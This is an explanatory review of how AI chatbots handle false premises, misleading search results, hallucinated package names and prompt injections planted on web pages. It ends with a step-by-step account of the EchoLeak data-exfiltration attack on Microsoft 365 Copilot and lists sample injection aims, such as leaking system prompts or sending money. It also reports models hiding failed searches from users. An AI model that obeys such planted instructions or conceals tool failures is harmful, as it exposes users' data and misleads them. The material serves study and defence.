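*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes the fullest test of commercial assistants on false premises. The researchers tested six models with web search switched on for 14 days in February 2026. Each day they collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 five-option multiple-choice questions per service, for 2,100 in total. The questions were about specific details, such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation.

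Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, followed by Grok 4 at 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro at 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 90.4%, GPT-5 at 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini at 69.0%. Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and English pages often gave different details from the Hindi article. More than 70% of all errors occurred because the search found nothing relevant or found a different source from the one needed to answer the question.

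The answer options made the questions easier. In a one-day trial in April, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the models had to answer in their own words, though their ranking stayed the same.

To test how models handle false premises, the researchers altered one fact in each question, such as who said something or when it happened, and added a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer". The test covered only English questions from the US and Canada service over four days, with 100 altered questions for each of four models. The models scored between 88 and 96% on unaltered questions from the same service, but only between 19 and 70% on the altered ones.

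| Model | Noticed the false premise | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time. It accepted the false premise in 64% of cases. Suzgun and colleagues think the models first took the user's version of events as fact and then searched for material that fitted it.

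The models rank differently in the two columns. Gemini 3 Pro detected the most false premises but came second on final answers, while Grok 4 came first on answers despite detecting far fewer. Grok chose the correct option without pointing out the false premise on at least 11 of the 100 questions. Claude detected the false premise but still chose a wrong option on at least 32. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that detecting a false premise and recovering the right answer are partly separate abilities, although they note that four models are a small sample.

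The scoring complicates the second half of that conclusion. The researchers counted a final answer as correct if the model abstained by choosing the sixth option, so a model that explained the error and then picked the option closest to the truth got no credit. Some of Claude's 32 failures may be of this kind, and in a normal conversation the user would have read the explanation.

The study also tested models that their developers have since replaced. A language model wrote the false premises, so the questions may not resemble the mistakes people make. Xiao and Yu's results suggest that the large differences between developers have persisted, but their test was too different for a comparison of the scores to show whether any developer has improved.

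### Three answers to one question

One of the altered news questions was what share of the policy proposals in Project 2025 the White House had started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation, the American think tank that published them. The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but attributed it to another organisation, the Center for Progressive Reform.

An assistant that accepts the premise would answer that the Heritage Foundation puts the share at 53%. A user who checked the article would find the number there and might not notice that the attribution was wrong. If they repeated the answer, they would attribute an outside group's estimate to the plan's publisher.

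An assistant that abstains would say it doesn't have enough information. This is the correct option in the test and misleads nobody, but the user doesn't learn that an estimate exists or that the question contained a mistake, and may well ask again in the same words.

An assistant that corrects the premise would explain that the 53% estimate comes from the Center for Progressive Reform and that the article gives no figure from the Heritage Foundation. The test had no option for this answer, although it is the most useful of the three. It is also the hardest to produce, because the model has to notice the mismatch and attribute the figure to the right organisation.

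### What a score rewards

A model that refuses to answer anything gets a perfect score on a test made up entirely of trick questions. Jung and Gonen did find that models that often abstained on invented names also tended to abstain on real ones. Omar and colleagues' cases and the AdversaRiskQA prompts all contain something false, so they would also reward a model that refuses everything.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, compared several methods for catching false premises, including one that lists a question's assumptions and checks each in turn. They also tested the methods on questions whose premises were true. In almost every setting, methods that did better on false premises did worse on these questions, because they "corrected" true assumptions too.

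How much this matters depends on how common false premises are. The researchers examined 100 real questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13 of them. They then combined the two average scores in that proportion:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T,$$

where $V_F$ is the score on questions with a false premise and $V_T$ the score on sound ones. By this measure, the best method was simply to ask the model the question, with no special checking.

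In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of the false assumptions in one set of questions but accepted only 76.3% of the true ones. If it checked 1,000 questions with one assumption each, and 130 of those assumptions were false, it would correctly object to about 122 false assumptions and wrongly object to about 206 true ones. Correct objections would outnumber wrong ones only if more than about 20% of the questions had a false assumption.

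This calculation is rough. A sample of 100 questions is too small to give a precise proportion, and the researchers expect false premises to be more common in fields such as medicine and law, where people often lack the background knowledge to spot them. Gemini 3 Flash was also the only large commercial model in the study, and a better fact-checker would change the balance. The weighted score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, although an unchallenged false assumption about a drug dose could injure someone, while a needless objection to a question about a film wastes a few seconds. An assistant that handles medical questions might therefore reasonably accept many more needless objections than one that recommends films.

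## How search results produce false answers

A model that uses search can check its answers against web pages, so it makes fewer errors than one that answers from memory. But search also makes new errors possible. The model may misreport a page it cites or accurately repeat a page that is false.

### What search corrects

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested models with and without search. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming, and used 500 of them to limit the cost. A second language model added two follow-up questions to each, for three turns per conversation. The researchers told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge then looked up the source, reading the full text where it could, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support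 the claim. For programming, it checked whether the packages and functions in each response existed.

Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across the four fields from 60.0% to 30.2%, the lowest rate in the study. The average for GPT-5.2 with reasoning fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. But with search on, Opus did slightly worse on programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law.

These rates are high because the questions call for detailed answers about obscure material. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's older model o3 answered 95.4% correctly and 4.6% wrongly when it could browse, according to OpenAI's report *ChatGPT agent*. The agent itself scored 91.4%, partly because its more thorough research turned up possible mistakes in the answer key. Models with search therefore make few errors when the answer is a single fact on an easily found page.

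Errors also carried over within a conversation. In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared. Each answer goes back into the context, so the model builds on its own mistakes as well as on what it finds.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

The results for research questions show which errors search removed. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference is wrong or if the cited source doesn't support it. Subtracting the claims with wrong references from the total number of hallucinations therefore leaves those that cite the right source but aren't supported by it.

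| Model | Wrong reference | Right reference, claim unsupported | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but it barely changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cited a correct source which did not support them.

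Search results can lead to false answers because a search tool usually returns a title, an address and a short extract for each page. A model can identify a paper correctly from these, but the claim may concern a detail deep in the text. If the model doesn't or can't open the document, it may fill in the detail itself. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which the researchers think explains much of the difference between the two models.

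In one example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA as evidence that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. In fact, the designers required answers that would not change over time. A user who clicked the citation would find a real paper on the right subject and would have to read some of it to discover the error.

The judge agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%. The rates could therefore be off by several points, but an error of that size can't explain a figure as high as 46%.

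Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged a mistake, though the test doesn't measure citation errors separately. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which describes the finding, only a small fraction of these claims were fabricated and the rest lacked citations.

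### A false article at the top of the results

A model that reports a page faithfully can still give a false answer if the page is wrong. On the live web, researchers can't easily measure how much harm one false page does, because they don't control the other results and the model may already know the answer. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided both problems by having GPT-5 write four imaginary worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites about invented laws, companies and events. They discarded questions that GPT-5 could often answer without the articles, which left 587 questions.

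Each model could search the articles and open any number of them, within a limit of 100 rounds of tool use. It answered every question ten times with normal search results and ten times with one false article added as the top result of its first search. The model could still search again and open the true articles.

In one question, the user asks for the maximum fine per violation under an invented law. At least four independent articles give $2.5 million. A false article puts the fine at $8.7 million, cites a made-up study, and dismisses the lower figure as a common error taken from an early draft.

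| Model | Correct, normal results | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly, with or without the false article. On a sample of 50 questions, people using the same search tool answered 98% correctly with normal results and 93% with the false article, so the true articles contained enough evidence to find the answer.

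The models hardly searched more when the false article appeared in the results. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls per question with normal results and 6.61 with the false article. In the example about the fine, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and stopped. Reading more didn't always help. GPT-5 sometimes opened five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false answer of $8.7 million.

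The researchers also had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100%. Confidence stayed high even when accuracy fell sharply, and GPT-4o rated its wrong answer about the fine at 90%. Users couldn't have relied on these ratings to spot wrong answers. The prompt had already told the models to be sceptical, warned that articles might contain fabrications and recommended comparing several sources, so a general warning was not enough.

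Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability. Their experiment can't confirm this because they always put the false article first. The article's text could also explain the result, since it was written to contradict the right answer and, in the example, gave reasons to dismiss the other sources. The same article in fifth place might have misled the models nearly as much. To separate the effects of rank and text, researchers would need to move the article down the results without changing its text.

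All six models are now old, and newer ones may weigh evidence better. In Xiao and Yu's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did so once it had opened a document supporting the right answer. But the user supplied the wrong answer in those tests, so the result may not apply to a false article at the top of the search results.

The attack is practical because website owners already compete for the top position through search engine optimisation and paid placement, and because the article contains no hidden commands for a filter to detect.

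### Conflicting and unhelpful results

Search results can mislead a model without anyone intending it, for example when pages are out of date or describe a different event with a similar name. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions that produce such results in an ordinary search engine. Six researchers spent eight months on the questions, averaging more than an hour on each. The larger set, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions, including a core of 111, called Seal-0, that several 2025 models failed to answer in any of 10 to 15 attempts.

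GPT-5, which the researchers tested later, answered 15.3% of Seal-0 questions correctly without search and 43.2% with it. On Seal-Hard, search raised its accuracy from 37.8% to 63.8%. The low scores on Seal-0 partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions, so they don't measure how often search fails in normal use.

Search made some models less accurate. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fell from 22.4% to 11.0% on Seal-Hard. On questions whose answers never change, which a model could have learned in training, it fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. DeepSeek-R1 could apparently answer some of these questions correctly without search, but got them wrong when given the results. It had no search tool of its own and received Google results pasted into its prompt, while GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, so part of the difference between the two may come from the software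 around the models.

Pham and colleagues also separated questions whose search results mix right and wrong answers from those whose results don't contain the answer at all. With search, o3 correctly answered 34.7% of the first group and 30.0% of the second. Missing evidence might be the bigger problem, but with only 254 questions in total, a gap this small could be due to chance.

### False claims in the news

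NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, regularly tests how chatbots respond to false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was more than 28%, according to the company's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

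These percentages depend on how NewsGuard chooses its cases. It starts with claims spreading online that it has already found to be false, ten of them in the January audit. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The rate therefore measures how chatbots perform on selected difficult cases, some of them deliberate attempts at misuse, and doesn't mean that a third of their news answers are false. Five of the six models correctly answered at least 85% of Suzgun and colleagues' multiple-choice questions about ordinary news.

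Rankings of individual chatbots are even less certain. Each chatbot gives only 30 responses, three for each of ten claims, so a single response changes its rate by more than three percentage points. In August 2025, Claude's rate was 10% and Inflection's was 57%, a gap too large for one or two responses to explain. But The Decoder gives Gemini's rate as 16.67%, which would be only two responses more than Claude's.

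Some of the increase since 2024 may have come from chatbots refusing fewer questions. Axios notes that in 2024 most chatbots declined to answer most questions about news and politics. A refusal doesn't repeat a false claim, so a chatbot that starts answering can score worse even if its knowledge hasn't changed. But Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated almost half of them a year later.

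In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with four search engines by asking each 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Each story had one neutral question and one leading question, and none of the prompts were malicious. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

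Search engines failed to challenge the false stories more often than chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above search results. NPR counted a page of links as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood without question. This was fairly generous to the search engines, because a page that passed could still lead readers to a false story. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context.

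One such response came from Meta AI, which attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had not published the story, which came from a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI mentioned that it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of the response.

AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to work by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack that NPR cites. In NPR's own test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. A chatbot may therefore handle a famous falsehood with many published corrections better than a new or obscure one.

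### When the search tool doesn't work

A search can also fail altogether. If the model then answers from memory without saying that the search failed, the user may assume that it checked the web. OpenAI tests for this by giving a model a task that would normally require a search, making the search tool unavailable, and counting how often the final message doesn't acknowledge the problem. Even a correct answer can fail this test, because it measures whether the model is honest about how it produced the answer.

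With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol hid failed searches ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated version of the test, it did so nearly 16 times as often as GPT-6 Sol. The improvement was smaller for OpenAI's fastest models, with GPT-5.6 Luna hiding failed searches almost three times as often as GPT-6 Luna. These ratios don't show how often the newer models still do this. OpenAI ran the test without its products' standard instructions against such omissions, so the rates in ChatGPT may be lower.

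### Invented names that attackers can register

An invented name usually refers to nothing, but an attacker can sometimes make it refer to something harmful. Programmers build software from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code downloaded from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a language model writes code, it names the packages to install, and some of them don't exist.

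To exploit this, an attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names it invents and uploads malicious code under them. When the model later suggests one to a programmer, the installation command downloads the attacker's code instead of failing. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that collecting names on the scale of his study costs about $1,160 in model fees. Uploading is free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first package. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

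In the earlier benchmark, *We have a package for you!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples. The models invented 205,474 different package names. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026, then looked up the package names in the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named hadn't existed when the models wrote the code, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was not much worse than the rest, as earlier open models had been.

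All five models in the study invented the same 104 package names. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different names invented, but they accounted for about 42% of the times a model named a package that didn't exist. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of several companies' models, although the registries' rules block some of them.

Attackers don't seem to have exploited this widely. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or people protecting a name. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware.

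The models in this study wrote their code from memory. An assistant with search could look up each package first, which would catch a name that nobody has registered but not one that an attacker has registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the package names invented by small models running on a user's own computer were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of real ones. The assistant would therefore also need to check who published a package and whether it does what the programmer needs.

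Invented web addresses carry a similar risk. If a model makes up a plausible domain name for a bank's help page, anyone can buy that domain and put a fake login form there. If the invented page is on the bank's real domain, an outsider normally can't create it and the user gets an error. A browsing assistant that opens the attacker's address is also exposed to prompt injection. Churilov's rates cover only packages, and models may invent addresses at quite different rates.

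## Malicious instructions found on the live web

Researchers search real web pages to find out how often agents come across planted instructions. For the two largest collections, one team searched an archive of public pages and another used pages that a browser agent had opened for its users.

### A search of 1.2 billion pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves billions of web pages each month. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a language model over so many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 fixed phrases. These were known injection phrases from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, plus variants made by swapping in synonyms.

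The same words also appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so not every match is an injection. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, the researchers confirmed 12,075 as injections. They added matches from Censys and Shodan, which scan internet addresses directly and can find servers that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

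Two reviewers did much of the checking by hand. They grouped similar matches, read representative pages, and looked individually at any matches that were still unclear. But they automatically accepted every match in the headers that a server sends ahead of a page, assuming that ordinary headers don't contain such phrases. Headers account for 7,887 of the injections, just over half, and 96% of these were in headers named "X-AI" or "X-LLM", so the assumption seems safe.

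Of the three sources, Common Crawl is the best for estimating how common injections are. About one in 124,000 of its pages and one in 87,000 of its hosts contained an injection. The rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular sites, where agents presumably spend much of their time, but higher for some kinds of site, such as job boards and shops.

### Who placed the instructions, and why

Of the injections found in Common Crawl, site operators placed 80.6% on their own sites. People who post job adverts, marketplace listings and similar material on platforms placed 17.6%. Only 1.8% were in comments, forum posts and other visitor contributions, the route many experiments assume.

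Most of the instructions are copies. In the full collection, 54 templates account for 95% of injections. The most common, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction to return random numbers. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all those in the study. The number of hosts may therefore overstate how many people independently decided to place injections on web pages.

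Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. Some have more than one, so the figures add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Example of what the text asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model's work | 8,894 | 1,864 | Print one word five million times |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't use the page for training |
| Detect AI agents | 3,096 | 245 | Start a job application with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it |
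| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Treat the page as the only reliable source on its subject |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system instructions |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task, for no evident purpose |

Data theft, the main concern in the analysis of browsing assistants' design, is rare. There are only 13 cases, and some look like jokes, such as an instruction to email a copy of the model's prompt along with a limerick about cheese. Reputation manipulation is more common, but more than a third of those injections came from a single host. The category also includes 48 attempts to make automated screening systems favor a job candidate.

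### What people see and what models do

About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Another 2,703 are in ordinary page elements, but the page's styling hides them. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of the injections. A further 1,583 had disappeared, so the researchers could not tell whether they had been visible.

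Hidden instructions aren't always deceptive. Site owners have long given instructions to software in places human visitors don't see, such as robots.txt, a file that lists pages the owner wants automated visitors to avoid.

To test whether the instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms, for 5,200 trials, and the researchers read every response.

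| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate of following the planted instruction was 8%, for the three smallest models on plain text. The two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, followed it in 5 of their 800 trials. Some of the rates for HTML and full responses were low because the pages were too long for some models to process, not because the models resisted the instruction. In six trials, a model recognised the planted instruction and still obeyed it, for instance by switching to German.

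These trials used no tools, so a successful injection could only spoil a summary. Plain text normally leaves out headers and comments. If the sample included instructions from those places, models given plain text never received them, and the rate for instructions that did reach a model would be higher than 3.9%.

### Pages that a browser agent opened

Chen and colleagues collected the pages for BrowseSafe++ from the work of a deployed browser agent between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The collection went through several stages:

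1. The agent's own classifier, a language model that looks for prompt injections, had flagged about 603,000 pages. The researchers added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 text patterns, which gave 1,152,315 candidates.
2. They removed duplicates, leaving 1,092,957 pages, and masked personal information.
3. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged every page twice. A page stayed in if at least four of the six votes said that it held an operative injection, meaning an instruction that tries to redirect an agent from its task. This left 58,036 pages.
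4. A model rewrote the text around each injection to remove private and identifying details. After further checks, 32,187 pages remained.

The last stage cut the set from 58,036 pages to 32,187, mostly by removing pages that were unsuitable for a benchmark, such as those where the injection didn't appear in all four page views, including the screenshot. The larger number is therefore a better indication of how much the researchers found.

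The injections in the finished benchmark appear to have far more threatening aims than those in Common Crawl. Of its 38,675 injections, 16,707 are meant to cause an unauthorised action, 12,995 to disrupt the task and 6,887 to extract data. An earlier benchmark supplied 6,488 of the injections, but these can't account for most of the difference.

### Why the two collections differ

The two teams used different methods to find injections and to confirm them.

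| | Khodayari and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Archive of public pages, plus two scanning services | Pages opened by a browser agent |
| Period | Mainly October 2025 | September 2025 to September 2026 |
| First filter | 3,963 phrases | Classifier and 25 text patterns |
| Candidates | 31,206 matches | 1,152,315 pages |
| Confirmation | Fixed rules and two human reviewers | Votes by three models |
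| Confirmed | 15,387 injections | 58,036 pages |

Khodayari and colleagues searched Common Crawl for a list of phrases, most of which openly tell a model to abandon its task. As a result, almost all of the injections they found (99%) do the same. In BrowseSafe++, only about 11% of injections are the type that tells a model to ignore earlier instructions. More of them give the model a new role or lead it through a chain of steps. A classifier can recognise these without a fixed phrase, but the phrase search probably missed many like them.

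The pages also came from different parts of the web. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, but an agent working for a user can open the user's documents and mail. About 19% of the pages in BrowseSafe++ (5,993 of 32,187) came from shared documents and email.

The vote confirmed an injection on 5.3% of the candidate pages, but the classifier or a text pattern had already flagged every candidate as suspicious, so the figure doesn't apply to web pages in general. How often the agent encountered an injection depends on the total number of pages it opened, which the paper doesn't give. If it opened a billion pages, the 58,036 confirmed pages would be about one in 17,000. If it opened ten billion, the rate would be about one in 172,000, lower than in Common Crawl. The larger collection therefore doesn't show that injections are more common on the pages people use.

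Chen and colleagues' method may also count harmless text. Many people keep chatbot prompts in shared documents, and a prompt that assigns a role could look like an attempt to redirect an agent. Human reviewers checked about a tenth of the rewritten pages for leftover private details, realistic layout and whether the attack was plausible in its setting, but they didn't investigate who had written the text or why. The models' votes establish that a page contains text that could redirect an agent, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker put it there.

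### What companies have found

In April 2026, Google reported on its search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. It searched for common injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each match fitted the rest of the page, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from material teaching readers about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep agents away. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, and none of significant scale used the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. It also found commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but considered the example it gave unlikely to succeed.

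Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or many thousands. Common Crawl also doesn't save exactly the same pages each month, and two months of data can't establish a trend. The security company Forcepoint published similar evidence in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

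Microsoft (2026) found that some ordinary businesses add instructions for chatbots to the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Each button uses a link with a prefilled prompt, which asks for a summary and also tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves this to its memory, it may favour the company in later, unrelated conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses, including a health service, a financial blog and a security company. Free software makes the buttons easy to add, and its makers market it as a way to get cited by AI.

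Microsoft counted attempts to alter chatbots' memories, but not how many succeeded. The effect of the prompts varied between chatbots and over time, and some behaviour that people had reported in Microsoft's own Copilot no longer occurred. The prompts work only if someone clicks the link. They don't tell the model to ignore anything, so a search for phrases that do would probably miss them.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, contains the clearest signs of criminal intent. One page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments, and included 24 attempts to get an AI advert-screening system to approve it. Another website had instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, and a site imitating a betting company had instructions to recommend it as the only official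 site. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on advert screening had worked.

Unit 42 grades each injection by the harm it would do if it succeeded. A hidden sentence telling an agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical, even if no agent would obey it. Attempts at data destruction made up 14.2% of the injections the team detected, second to irrelevant output at 28.6%. Instructions were most often placed in visible text, at 37.8%, far above the share in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The reason for the difference is unclear because Unit 42 gives percentages without totals and draws on monitoring data from its own company, Palo Alto Networks. The company also sells protection against these attacks.

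### Whether an instruction against scraping is an attack

Many site owners plant instructions because they don't want AI companies to copy their work. Whether researchers count these instructions as attacks can change their totals as much as their search method does.

Site owners have a reasonable case for using instructions to protect content or detect bots. They can decide what to put on their own pages, and robots.txt is only a request, which AI agents don't consistently respect, according to research cited by Khodayari and colleagues. Khodayari and colleagues class such instructions as defensive and say that neither site owners nor the makers of agents are solely at fault. Unit 42 puts harmless anti-scraping text in its lowest severity category.

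Instructions meant to stop the collection of training data can also affect a person who asks an assistant to summarise one article, and who may get random numbers instead of a summary. The model can't tell whether a worried author or a thief wrote an instruction, since either can present it as site policy. If an assistant obeyed every such instruction, attackers could easily get theirs obeyed by presenting them the same way.

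Protection and disruption are also hard to separate in the data. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. One instruction is to return random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains on the site. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but many of these owners probably use it for protection. Google found an instruction that goes further by luring agents to a page that never finishes loading, which could waste an ordinary user's time and money as well as a scraper's.

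It is better to judge an instruction on a web page by what it would make the assistant do than by the page owner's motive. A notice against training on a page concerns the owner's own material, and an assistant can report it to the user without treating it as a command. Unit 42's article opens with a similar notice warning AI agents not to follow the malicious examples quoted in the article. An instruction to abandon the user's request or spend the user's money interferes with the user's affairs, whoever wrote it. It is reasonable to call that an attack on the user, even if the writer was targeting a scraper.

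### What the searches miss

Both large collections leave out injections that their first filter didn't recognise. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a minimum, because their phrases can miss injections with other languages, disguised spelling or unfamiliar wording, and their method doesn't read images. Chen and colleagues' collection depends on what the agent's classifier and the 25 patterns flagged. It contained 481 combinations of attack type, placement and goal by the end of 2025, and 133 new ones had appeared by late September 2026. A list of phrases therefore becomes less complete as attackers change their methods.

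A single snapshot of the web is also more likely to include instructions that stay online longer. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive and found an injection in 93% of those from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier. This shows that many injections last, but the sample contained only pages that still had one in October 2025. A crawler that visits a page once a month has roughly a 1 in 30 chance of finding an instruction posted there for a single day.

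Targeted attacks are even harder to find. A website can show an injection only to visitors that appear to be AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean page. An attacker can also put an injection in an email to one employee or in a shared document, which no public archive would contain. Data from a deployed agent captures some of these attacks, but only those that reach that agent's users and that its filters detect. The near-absence of data theft in Common Crawl is therefore weak evidence about attacks on email and private documents, where an attacker would have more to gain.

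None of these searches shows how often users' assistants obeyed the injections. In BrowseSafe-Adapt, revising the injections made them far more successful, but most of those now on the web are fixed text, and the people who wrote them seem to have done little to adapt them to particular agents. An attacker who did adapt them would need only a few pages, too few to noticeably change the totals in a search of a billion pages.

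## Attacks demonstrated on released products

Unlike most people who plant instructions on the live web, security researchers adapt their attacks to a particular assistant. They try to get past the safeguards of a released product, using test accounts and harmless data, and usually tell the company before they publish. Their case reports therefore cover the whole product, which most sandbox experiments don't. But a case report usually describes a single successful attack and leaves out how many attempts failed.

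### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions by searching the mail and files its user can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of that material by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's report.

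The attacker needed no account at the victim's company. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything, which makes this a "zero-click" attack, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attack got past a separate safeguard at almost every step:

1. Microsoft scanned incoming text for prompt injections. The attacker worded the email as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the scan let it through.
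2. When the user asked about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. Following the email, the model wrote a link to the attacker's server with the most sensitive details in the address. Copilot's software removed outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
3. To avoid the need for a click, the attacker had the model write the link as an image address, which the chat window loads automatically.
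4. The window could load images only from approved sites. One of these was a Teams service that fetches previews of other pages, so the attacker sent the request through that.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. At most, the user would have seen a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details in June. Customers did not need to install anything, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do, not whether anyone has exploited it.

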